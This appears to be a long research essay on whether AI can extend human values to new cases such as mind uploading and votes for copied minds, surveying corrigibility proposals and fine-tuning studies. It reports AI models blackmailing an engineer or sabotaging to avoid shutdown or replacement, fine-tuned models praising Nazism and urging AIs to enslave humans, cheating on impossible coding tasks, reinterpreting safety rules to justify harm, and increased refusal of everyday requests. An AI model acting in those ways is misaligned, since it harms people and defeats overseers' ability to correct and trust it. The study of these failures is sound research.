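Strange motives make the second and third steps harder. Yudkowsky and Soares expect failure here because a superintelligent AI would have more options, and so would constantly be in situations unlike its training. Carlsmith considers this plausible but avoidable. He thinks developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then test it extensively at that level of capability before giving it any. He still calls relying on powerful AIs with alien motives "extremely scary", and wants people to use early systems to find a better method.

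### Stopping or asking in unfamiliar cases

An AI that refuses obvious wrongs still needs a way to handle cases where it can't tell whether something is wrong. A companion proposal is that it should notice when a case is unfamiliar and be cautious. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and now finds a vase in its way. Its training is equally consistent with breaking the vase being bad, good or unimportant. Developers could add vases to the training, but they can't add everything or have somebody watch every robot all the time. So the robot itself should recognise its uncertainty, leave the vase alone and ask.

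Researchers working on this proposal have tried it in a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin that the player must reach was always against the right-hand wall, so the AI had no way to learn whether its goal was to reach the coin or the wall. The researchers then moved the coin and let the AI ask a mentor for help. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did badly, and the AI did better with a simple rule of asking for help after spending a while on a level without solving it.

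The result matters because a situation can look familiar even though something important about it has changed. An upload who phones the hospital about his prescription might seem to an AI like any other patient. The simple rule wouldn't help there either, since the AI could finish the call without getting stuck.

Most learning methods with mathematical guarantees depend on trying every kind of behaviour, which is acceptable only if the learner can recover from any mistake. Researchers in the same programme designed a learner that asks a mentor in order to avoid mistakes it can't undo. They proved that, as time goes to infinity, its performance approaches the mentor's and the rate at which it asks falls to zero. A further result, under stronger assumptions, is that a learner with no mentor does as well as possible in the long run if it always has a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.

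Both results depend on someone else to solve the hardest part of the problem. The first judges success by the mentor's performance, so it is reassuring only where the mentor knows what to do, and no doctor has experience of judging whether a copy of a man is the same man. A learner can also stop asking the mentor only if answers about earlier cases carry over to later ones. The second result needs an option that is certain not to be catastrophic, and such an option is easier to find for a task on a worktop than for a decision about a dying person.

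Language models have some capacity for this sort of caution, but developers have to encourage it. After pretraining, the probabilities a model assigns to the answers in a multiple-choice test are a good guide to how often each is right. Later training makes the probabilities less accurate, though they still help predict which answers are correct. In another experiment, models that could take actions tended to continue even when there was danger. The researchers added a note to the models' instructions saying that they could quit, and should do so unless they could rule out harmful consequences. Safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. This is an impressive gain from a short note, but the researchers tested only dangers they already knew how to grade.

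An AI that didn't want to cooperate could hide its doubts. The researchers accept this and offer their methods as part of training, not as a way to catch a hostile system. They suggest leaving the AI uncertain about its own objective so that it has a reason to ask people about it. Carlsmith points out that such an AI would also have a reason to get this information in ways people wouldn't want, such as scanning their brains, and might stop deferring to them once it was no longer uncertain.

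### Armstrong's objection

Armstrong, who regards value generalisation as vital to alignment, doubts that developers can avoid the problem like this. He spent years looking for ways to make an AI safe without giving it human values in full. His designs included AIs that only answer questions from inside a sealed environment, AIs that have as little effect on the world as possible, and AIs that don't care whether somebody switches them off. He says these designs work to some extent, but only by being very limited.

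The clearest example is the AI designed to be exactly indifferent to one way of being turned off. It won't try to stop anyone from pressing its off-button, but it also won't protect the button or build one into the other AIs it creates. It might start a destructive plan that nobody can reverse, or melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. The designers wanted people to remain able to stop the AI, and indifference to a button achieves only a small part of that. Armstrong argues that to achieve the rest, the AI would have to extend the idea of being interruptible to new situations and weigh it against other things people care about.

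He makes the same argument about an AI that asks for permission, which should get an uncoerced answer from a well-informed person. Coercion is hard to define. Pointing a gun at someone is plainly coercion, but people would want an AI to say "Do this or your child dies; there's no time to explain" if that were true, unless the AI had arranged the danger or could have prevented it sooner. Being well informed is just as hard to define. A list of where every atom will end up would be accurate but useless, so the AI has to summarise, and decide whether to mention the suffering of insects. To define a fair question, the AI's designers have had to bring in much of the rest of human morality.

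Armstrong concludes from such cases that developers can't split alignment into simpler parts and solve them separately, at least not without value generalisation. He also expects the gaps in any definition to matter out of proportion to their number. An AI that tries hard to score well will look for unusual ways to meet its goal, where a high score is easiest to get and least likely to be what people wanted. Following people's present wishes wouldn't prevent this, because people have no settled view on what counts as a trick in situations they have never imagined.

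Carlsmith has a good answer to the worry that an AI will search for odd cases, since he wants AIs that use honesty and obedience to rule actions out, not as goals to maximise. But his answer doesn't cover the commemorative coin, because the indifferent AI isn't looking for a loophole. It melts the button because its goals give it no reason not to. Understanding why people want an off-switch would stop it, since melting the button defeats that purpose. This understanding requires no new moral concept, and an AI that learned from human writing may well have it.

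Armstrong grants that his arguments show only that some value generalisation is needed. A method might work with only a partial ability to extend values, or might draw on people's ability to extend them. This brings him closer to Carlsmith than their slogans suggest, but they still disagree about how far an AI must be able to extend values by itself before people can trust it to ask the right questions.

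### Manipulation as the hard case

Carlsmith concedes that even a modest AI must extend the concept of manipulation well, because mistakes about it could do permanent harm. Yet people understand manipulation poorly. For example, they agree that brainwashing is manipulative but disagree about emotional rhetoric. Experience of how advertisers influence customers, or parents influence small children, will be of limited help, because neither advertisers nor parents can predict and steer people's reactions nearly as well as an advanced AI could.

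An AI that is unsure whether it is being manipulative often can't settle the matter by asking. Carlsmith gives three reasons:

- The situation may be too complicated for a person to follow, such as an exchange that involves a million bots and an intricate data structure.
- There may be no time to ask.
- The way the AI puts the question may decide the answer. If it knows that one wording will get a yes and another a no, then choosing a wording already raises the question of manipulation.

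The last reason is the most damaging, because the AI was supposed to avoid extending people's values by asking them what they want. The dying man might agree to the scan if the AI tells him "you will wake up in the computer", and refuse if it says "a copy of you will wake up after you have died". A doctor could also influence him unwittingly, but an AI that could predict his answer to each wording couldn't claim that its influence was accidental. It could give him both descriptions, but their order might still sway him.

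Flagrant manipulation remains easy to recognise, and a rule against choosing words for the answer they will produce would exclude much more. But the rule wouldn't tell the AI which wording to choose when it can foresee the effect of each one. Carlsmith concludes that even fairly minimal safety requires superintelligent AIs to be able and disposed to extend the concept of manipulation in ways people would endorse. He suspects the same is true of honesty, and of some policy decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as how people settle space.

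Carlsmith wants to postpone as many of these problems as possible. Developers would first build AIs that don't go rogue, then use them to work out how to build AIs whose concepts and reasoning are closer to ours. Decisions about space might wait for those later systems, but developers have to address manipulation sooner, because the AIs that help with the research will already be talking to the researchers.

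Postponement also makes a good outcome depend more on human judgement, because an AI that defers to people relies on them to ask for the right things. Participants in one online discussion considered a future in which people settle into permanent bliss and never address animal suffering, though they would have cared about it if they had stopped to think. A perfectly obedient AI would let this happen. People have made that kind of mistake without machines, so the example is a weak argument for letting an AI decide for them. It is a better argument for an AI that reminds people of what they are leaving out, though such an AI would need some idea of what they would think important.

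The view is most defensible for acts that nearly everyone would recognise as wrong, and for cases in which the AI can safely wait for someone able to decide. These probably include most of an AI assistant's everyday work. In other cases, the AI needs at least some of the ability that Armstrong wants to build, so even on this view, part of the problem of extending values remains.

### What the view implies for uploading

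A cautious AI would give the dying man the facts and leave the decision to him. If someone later told it to erase the copy, it would stop and ask, because erasing can't be undone and might be killing. It could do both without knowing whether the copy was him.

Waiting is harder to justify while the man is alive, because he may die before anyone can scan him, whereas the vase will still be there tomorrow. If the AI does nothing because the case is unfamiliar, he loses whatever chance of survival the scan offered. If it goes ahead, it may end his life early and create somebody new. The hospital could avoid leaving this choice to the AI by asking patients to record their wishes while they are well and by deciding what to do for those who haven't. An AI could easily follow such a policy, but people would have to write it before the first patient needed it.

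The problem returns when the copy gives the AI orders. Suppose the man told his AI to obey only him, and the copy now asks it to transfer his savings. To follow the man's instruction, the AI must decide whether the copy is him, which is the question it was meant to leave to others. A court or a developer could set a rule that copies have no authority until a judge says otherwise, and the AI could apply that rule without deciding who the copy is.

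The problem could also arise sooner than the plan allows for. Carlsmith mentions uploading itself, which he calls whole brain emulation, as one way people might later get help with questions too subtle for early AIs. Before getting that help, researchers who took this route would have to decide whether it was acceptable to pause, copy or delete the emulated people.

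## Whether people agree on unprecedented cases

The four views disagree first about determinacy, or whether human values give a settled answer in a new situation. If people who meet such a situation tend to reach the same answer and keep to it, the view that values stop giving answers far from familiar life is too pessimistic. If people stay divided however long they think, there is no shared answer for an AI to find. Nobody can yet observe people living with copied minds, for example, so the evidence comes from situations that were new in the past, experiments and surveys about imaginary cases, and attempts to plan institutions in advance.

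### Death after the ventilator

Doctors used to declare death when a patient had no breathing, heartbeat or pulse, a neurologist recalls in Scientific American's *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer*. The brain stopped working within minutes of the heart, so nobody had to decide which of the two mattered. Then ventilators began to keep hearts and lungs going in patients whose brains had been destroyed.

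In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed to count such patients as dead. Its two practical reasons were the burden of caring for them and the controversy that the old criteria could cause over organs for transplant. *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023) recounts that in 1980 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, wrote a standard with the national medical and bar associations and a presidential commission. Under this standard, a person is dead once either heartbeat and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. All fifty states have adopted some form of it.

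People took only twelve years to agree on a new boundary between life and death, which counts against the idea that they cannot decide how to apply a concept once its usual signs no longer occur together. But the drafters based the standard on the belief that the brain coordinates the body's functions, so the body must soon die after the brain does. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, explains that this was wrong and that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis. Doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath dead in December 2013. Her family took her to New Jersey, where the law makes an exception for religious objectors, and her heart kept beating until June 2018. According to BioEdge's *UDDA and RUDDA*, only two-thirds of the states that adopted the standard used its full wording, and a person can be legally dead in one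 state and alive in another.

The Uniform Law Commission set out in 2020 to revise the standard, and its draft (2023) contained two options. One kept the old test, and the other replaced "irreversible" with "permanent", which usually means that a function won't restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it. Instead of the loss of all brain functions, the second option required coma, the end of spontaneous breathing and the loss of brainstem reflexes. This is closer to what doctors examine, since some patients they diagnose as brain-dead still have some brain function. America's Catholic bishops objected that the change would substitute "partial brain death" for whole brain death, as Angelus News reported. A survey of medical and patient organisations found support for revising the law but deep division over how, according to Medical Xpress (2023), and the commission paused its work.

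People therefore agree about what to do with most patients on ventilators but not about why. Doctors and bishops could accept the same rule for forty years because they rarely faced cases where they had to compare reasons. The history also can't show whether the Harvard committee discovered what people had always meant by death or chose a definition that suited hospitals. It is little help with uploading, because both options in the draft define death by the body alone, so a man whose brain was destroyed by a scanner would be dead under either, whatever the computer is running.

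### Loyalties in Yugoslavia

The redefinition of death was mainly about how to classify patients. The Croatian in Armstrong's Yugoslav example had to decide in 1991 which of his loyalties mattered most to him.

Census figures give some idea of how many people faced a similar choice. In 1981, about 379,000 people in Croatia gave their nationality as Yugoslav. In March 1991, three months before Croatia declared independence, 106,041 did. By 2021, only 942 did. But we can't tell from these figures what a loyal Yugoslav's values in 1985 implied about the choice in 1991. The censuses didn't track individuals, many of whom died or emigrated, and people in a war have good reasons to give the safe answer. An AI that had correctly predicted in 1985 which side a man would take might have been predicting how the war would affect him rather than what his values implied.

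Force has settled other open questions too. The American constitution had no rule for states trying to leave. In the winter of 1860, President Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government had no power to prevent it. Abraham Lincoln, his successor, claimed that power. Both could cite precedents, and Lincoln's reading became the accepted one because his side won the war.

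Some concepts split with less dispute. Honour once covered integrity, reputation, rank and chastity. Many people now judge these separately and feel no need to ask which of them was really honour. Future generations might likewise have separate words for the survival of a body and of a mind, and stop caring which one people used to mean, but the dying man's daughter would still need to know whether she had inherited his house.

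Armstrong also lists moralities based on honour, shame, guilt, law, religion and utility, and observes that they share many conclusions but have incompatible concepts and premises. The doctors and the bishops are in much the same position. Such agreement is good enough for existing cases, but it is only a weak reason to expect agreement on new ones.

### Experiments on order and wording

History mixes judgement with interest and force. Experiments can separate them by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the answers change.

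In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers said the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% of 152 respondents chose it. When they said 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome, only 22% of 155 did.

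Practice at moral argument doesn't seem to prevent this. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders to more than 300 professional philosophers and two larger comparison groups. In one pair, somebody can save five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing one person in front of it. The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everybody else's, and also changed which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a second study (2015), the same researchers made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. Neither this nor expertise on the specific issues reduced the effects.

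These results are a problem for the view that a little reflection will uncover a settled answer, but they don't show that moral judgement is mostly noise. Researchers choose finely balanced dilemmas, and if a new wording shifts a group's answers by ten percentage points, most of its members may have answered as they would have anyway. Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2016) re-examined the evidence on framing and argued that moral intuitions are considerably more reliable than critics had inferred from it.

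### Judgements about uploading

Philosophers who know the arguments about uploading still disagree about it. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked about it in their 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, not all of whom answered every question. 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person dies if a digital emulation replaces their brain, and 28% that the person survives. For a teleporter that rebuilds a traveller from new matter, 40% chose death and 35% survival. In their 2009 survey, the figures for the teleporter were 31% and 36%. Philosophers were no closer to agreement after eleven more years of debate, although the respondents weren't all the same people.

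Other people don't always share the assumption many philosophers bring to this debate, that nobody can be in two places at once. Sara Weaver and John Turri (2018), in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, told people stories in which a person is duplicated, and they consistently judged that the same person was in both places. So a son who can't believe his father is both in bed and in the computer may be less typical than he seems.

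Attitudes to uploading also depend on things that have little to do with whether anybody survives it. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) found that people who were more sensitive to sexual disgust, or more concerned with purity, condemned uploading more, while people familiar with science fiction approved of it more. Some people value purity, so it takes a moral judgement to decide whether to discount concern about it as a bias that better-informed people would lose.

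### Surveys on the rights of digital minds

Surveys of the American public find sympathy for digital minds but also strong opposition to creating them. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, 2025) reports nationally representative surveys from 2021 and 2023 that collected 3,500 responses. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, 69% supported banning it, and one in five thought that some AI systems were already sentient.

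In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public about AI systems that have experiences of their own. In each group, more people supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Both groups were divided over whether anyone should create such systems and what rights the systems should have.

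A respondent can favour a ban without having a view on what people would owe to a sentient machine that somebody built anyway. "Legal rights" could also mean anything from a rule against cruelty to the right to own property. The surveys are good evidence that no consensus exists today, but weaker evidence of what people would think after ten years of living beside such machines, because few respondents have probably had much reason to work out an opinion.

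### Votes for minds that can copy themselves

One person, one vote works partly because nobody can create new voters quickly, since a newborn usually can't vote for eighteen years. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that a software mind could be copied as fast as someone could buy the hardware.

Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, and one of them, an upload, makes 2,000 copies of herself. She and her copies are now 2,001 of the town's 3,000 minds, one more than two-thirds, so if they vote together they can amend a constitution that requires a two-thirds majority. For a bare majority, 999 copies would have been enough.

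While nobody could copy herself, the rule gave every mind an equal vote and also gave each of the 1,000 original voters equal influence. Now these two kinds of equality conflict:

| Rule | Share of votes held by the other 999 | Share held by the upload and her copies | Vote of each copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every mind has one vote | 33.3% | 66.7% | 1 |
| The upload shares her vote with her copies | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1/2,001 |
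| Copies vote after 18 years | 99.9%, later 33.3% | 0.1%, later 66.7% | 0, later 1 |

Sharing the vote preserves the influence of the original voters, but it gives a neighbour 2,001 times the voting power of a copy who may be just as thoughtful. The town could preserve both kinds of equality only by stopping her from making the copies, which would restrict her freedom to reproduce. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the production of such minds.

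Their test for a fair rule is whether people would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit births. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would probably keep the richest candidate from creating enough voters to win, perhaps by making each person share one vote with their duplicates. This applies familiar values persuasively to an unfamiliar case, since hardly anyone thinks a person should be able to buy an election, and doing it with copies is little different from doing it with bribes.

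People agree less on what to do instead. *Ideas wanted*, a forum post from the Future of Humanity Institute, asked readers which features of democracy could survive if people could be copied. Some commenters proposed dividing one vote among the copies, and others proposed waiting to give copies their own votes until they had diverged from the original. A critic replied that people could design copies that never diverge. One commenter wanted to outlaw running copies, while another said that a world in which he couldn't copy himself would be hell. If one person's property and welfare payments were divided equally among a hundred copies, each share might be too small to live on. Somebody asked whether an upload running at ten times human speed should have ten votes, since she would experience a four-year term as forty years.

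Some of the idea of equality still applies in these cases. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Bostrom and Shulman add that equal status needn't mean equal treatment in every respect. A law against torture can protect 2,000 copies without reducing the neighbours' protection, but a larger share of votes or money for one person leaves smaller shares for the others. A fund that paid 1,000 people a basic income would pay 3,000 people a third as much each. If the sum that supports a human for a day supports a digital mind for a year, dividing the fund by need could send most of it to the copies.

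*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that Bostrom and Shulman are adapting the spirit of human-rights declarations without noticing that the categories behind them won't last. The town's figures show why this worry is fair. They count every copy as a separate voter, but if 2,001 identical minds think the same thoughts at the same time, it isn't obvious whether they hold 2,001 opinions or one. Shulman and Bostrom themselves note that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the old one.

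### Whether reflection would bring agreement

People who expect values to carry over can reply that most of this disagreement comes from ignorance. Dale and Saad's possible targets for aligning an AI include the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and reasoned well. The dying man's relatives might agree if they knew more about what the copy remembers and how it thinks.

Better information can sometimes make a settled answer less settled, as it did when people learned that a body can live for years after brain death. Dale and Saad describe a similar possibility for digital minds. If someone concluded that people rank humans above other beings only because evolution favoured those who did, and gave up that ranking, the argument wouldn't supply a new one for comparing humans and AIs. People who reason carefully towards reflective equilibrium can also reach different conclusions,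 as the son could with his three convictions about the copy. The 2015 experiment is only modest evidence on this point, because a short pause during a questionnaire is very different from years of thought.

If informed people still disagreed, somebody would have to combine their preferences, perhaps by a referendum. But the result could depend on who can vote, which might be the question being decided. Suppose the town votes on whether copies are persons, and everybody votes in their own interest. The proposal passes by 2,001 to 999 if copies can vote and fails by 999 to 1 if they can't.

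Even if everyone eventually agrees, the sceptic can still say that the change looks like progress only to the people it produced, since every society does well by its own standards. Most people today think the abolition of slavery was a moral advance, but an ancient Egyptian might think that a world that had stopped worshipping Ra had gone badly wrong.

Uploading makes this objection stronger, because the technology would affect who is left to give an opinion. People who think scanning would kill them will refuse it and eventually die, while people who think they would survive will leave copies who remember expecting to survive and are sure that they did. After a century, nearly everybody might agree that uploading preserves the person, even if no argument had changed anyone's mind. By contrast, many people who had accepted slavery came to reject it, often after listening to those who had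 been enslaved, so the agreement on abolition is better evidence of an answer that people could find.

### Findings that would settle the matter

A good study would have to distinguish agreement that people reach by reasoning from agreement that depends on where they started. Researchers could recruit groups in several countries, give them all the same facts about uploading, and vary the order and wording of the cases. Each group would discuss the cases for months without hearing from the others. Researchers would then ask for verdicts, ask again a year later, and add cases that no group had discussed, such as a copy that has lost its last ten years of memory.

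If groups that began far apart reached the same verdicts, kept them and extended them to the new cases in the same way, that would seriously weaken the view that values give no settled answer. If the members of each group agreed with one another but their answer depended on which case they heard first, that would show that people can settle such questions even when their earlier values didn't determine the answer. Lasting disagreement within well-informed groups would be the most direct evidence that values give no settled answer.

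The study would need separate questions about whether the copy is the man, whether a hospital may delete it and whether it may vote. Every group could be divided over whether the copy is the man, while none was divided over whether a hospital may delete it. An AI looking after the copy would need an answer about deletion much sooner than one about identity.

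## Whether trained models apply value concepts soundly beyond their training

Even where people agree, as they might about deleting the copy, an AI can misjudge the case (a failure of comprehension) or judge it correctly and act against that judgment (a failure of motivation). Researchers can't observe how today's models treat real uploads, but they can train a model in one kind of situation and test it in another. Most of these experiments measure conduct, which depends on both comprehension and motivation. In a smaller group, researchers ask models for moral verdicts, which is closer to testing comprehension alone.

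Some of the early evidence came from the video game CoinRun. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin at the right-hand wall, then moved it elsewhere. The agents often ran past the coin to the wall, still dodging obstacles skilfully. This is a standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues a goal that scored well in training but isn't the one its designers intended. Comprehension and motivation are hard to distinguish in an agent this simple, because it has no concept of what its designers wanted separate from the goal it pursues. The difference is clearer in language models.

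### Bad conduct that spreads

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in Nature, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o. That is, they trained the finished model further, using 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

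The fine-tuning also changed the model in ways nobody had intended. The researchers asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers for harm. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. It said that AIs should enslave humans, gave violent advice and praised Nazi ideology. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

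More capable models were more susceptible. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker recent models, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini had lower rates than GPT-4o. Other teams found rates of up to 40% after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations.

Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The insecure code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the change, which seems to depend on what the code suggests about the intentions of whoever wrote it.

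The leading explanation is that the model adopts a character. In pretraining it learns to imitate many kinds of people, and later training determines which kind the assistant is. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who co-wrote the paper, argued that an assistant who is malicious about Python code and kind about everything else would have a very strange personality that doesn't appear in human writing. A generally malicious assistant also fits the training data and is more probable to begin with. OpenAI researchers found a "toxic persona" feature in a model's internal activity. Training on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthened this feature, and it then became active on unrelated questions.

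Evans's team produced a similar change without any bad conduct in the training data. They fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the team had kept politics out of the training data.

If the character explanation is right, a model that generalizes from security holes to violent advice connects the two much as people do, through something like malice. The classroom comparison suggests that the model also pays attention to intent. This supports the view that models share human concepts and can apply them to new subjects. But here the model applied the concept with a bad motive, and a better grasp of it might only have made the model more consistently malicious.

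This explanation is incomplete, however. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason for such broad effects contested. It reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful things directly. A single villainous persona wouldn't produce that difference. The effect was also uneven. Four in five of GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable, and unacceptable answers became more common when a question resembled the training data in format, for example by requiring an answer in Python.

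A model may also treat situations differently because of details that have no moral significance. Evans told Qureshi about a model trained mostly on ordinary recipes, along with some seafood recipes that contained poison. It suggested freelancing when someone asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when the question was about making money quickly in the maritime industry. Its concept of theft was presumably the same in both conversations, but the maritime context changed what it recommended.

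### Good conduct that spreads

Evans expects narrow training in good behaviour to spread too, and several studies from 2026 found that it does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a known failure of Anthropic's models. In one fictional test, an AI agent learns that its operators mean to shut it down and that it could stop them by blackmailing an engineer. Across this test and two others, which tempted the AI to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

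They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant behaved just as well but also reasoned about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With about three times as much of this data (85 million tokens, which are words or parts of words), it fell to about 1%.

A quite different set of examples did as well with just 3 million tokens. In these conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate rose to 19%.

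In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Experimental models that recalled the constitution better also tended to commit less blackmail. But models, even the later Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. A model can apparently learn what its values are supposed to be without fully adopting them.

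Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that explanations can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on different documents about its intended values. The first copy's documents attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the second's attributed them to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on the same examples of those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

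Several rules fit the cheeses equally well, as with the inhabitants of the sandbox village. The documents supplied the missing guidance, but only because somebody had already decided which value the cheeses should stand for. Developers could give similar guidance for "person" if they knew which rule they wanted.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on an email agent that discovers its company may replace it. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. A comparison method, which trained the models on good answers and the reasoning behind them, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough data, though, that method did about as well on Qwen3-32B.

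The same researchers compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that added detailed subrules. Both additions improved conduct. With the bare list, the first model reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm in 20% of cases. Subrules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%. For the second model, the rate fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and to zero with explanations. This modestly supports those who want AIs to understand why people have a rule, though explicit detail also helped.

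OpenAI's evidence covers more kinds of conduct. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual training with conversations that rewarded fifteen traits, such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

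In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a general test of misalignment rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be due to chance.

In a further check, a model was trained on the full set of conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness instead of the fifteen traits. It showed no significant gain, so the reward mattered more than the subject of the conversations. The trait-trained model refused more everyday requests (2.7%, up from 1.5%), but it also scored better on questions that neither model refused. Part of the improvement may come from the model recognising tests, though scores also rose on 14 of 16 evaluations drawn from real use.

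The same model also improved by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and by 7.1 on programming, so some of its better medical advice may come from more medical knowledge rather than more concern for patients.

### Different reasons for the same refusals

Models that behave alike in training can still learn different principles. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, which they had trained only to be helpful. It gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned copies under four constitutions, based respectively on consequences, duties, virtues and subordination to humans. They trained each copy on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers. In the narrow versions, the other half dealt only with harassment or only with illegal acts.

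Every narrow version also became safer on kinds of harm the researchers had removed from its training data. Even the worst one gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original. But the models also came to differ in their moral views. Across 360 statements of moral belief, those trained on consequentialist refusals agreed more with utilitarian statements, while those trained on duty-based refusals agreed more with statements about following moral rules.

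The models refused much the same requests for different reasons, which could lead them to behave differently in other situations. Scott Alexander similarly compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track before diverging. The models' safety ranking also changed with how far the tests were from their training. The virtue-based model was safest after varied training, but the consequentialist model was safest after training on harassment alone.

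The subordinate model was the least safe after varied training, but this is only weak evidence against AIs that defer to people. The experiment used one small model, and the constitution drew on Aristotle's account of natural subordinates, which is very different from Carlsmith's proposal.

### How far the tests lay from the training

| Study | Trained on | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Betley and colleagues | Insecure code | Open questions about other subjects |
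| Kutasov and colleagues | Advice to users facing a dilemma | An AI agent tempted to commit blackmail, sabotage or framing |
| Li and colleagues | Documents about intended values, then short conversations | An email agent that may be replaced |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Conversations about health | Deception, cheating at programming and other misconduct |
| Del Pinal and colleagues | Harassment, or illegal acts | Other kinds of harmful request |

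These are real changes of subject, format and stakes. Giving a user good advice about temptation is easier than resisting it, so it is impressive when a model trained to do the first also does the second. But the test is sometimes closer to the training than it looks. The documents that Li and colleagues used discussed self-preservation at length and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, so although the email test put the model in an unfamiliar situation, the training had already supplied the principle it needed.

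In all these tests, "person", "threat" and "lie" also had their usual meanings. Nearly everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, and the models had read many stories about it. None of the tests separated features that normally go together, as uploading a mind would. The results are good evidence that conduct can carry over between familiar subjects, but they don't show how a model would apply the concept of a person to an uploaded copy.

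### Moral judgement on altered and unfamiliar cases

Studies of moral judgement address that question more directly, and their results are less encouraging. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) confirmed an earlier finding that models' ratings of 30 moral scenarios closely match people's. But the ratings no longer matched closely after small changes to the wording. People thought it much worse to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones, but the models rated the two about equally. People also objected to trapping stray cats but not to trapping rats.

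The original scenarios may have been in the models' training data, in which case the first result shows little about how the models handle new scenarios. But the models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, all well behind today's best. The study therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a familiar test can overstate comprehension than to the claim that current models would fail the altered test.

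The same caution applies to an older comparison of questions that name a value with questions that leave it implicit. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about dignity. All three could explain dignity and did well when the question mentioned it, as in a story about a policeman who orders an Indian man off a pavement in South Africa. In four scenarios that didn't mention the value at stake, the three systems clearly succeeded in only one of twelve attempts and had mixed results in two. Failing to notice an unnamed value would be serious at the dying man's bedside, where nobody may say which values are at stake.

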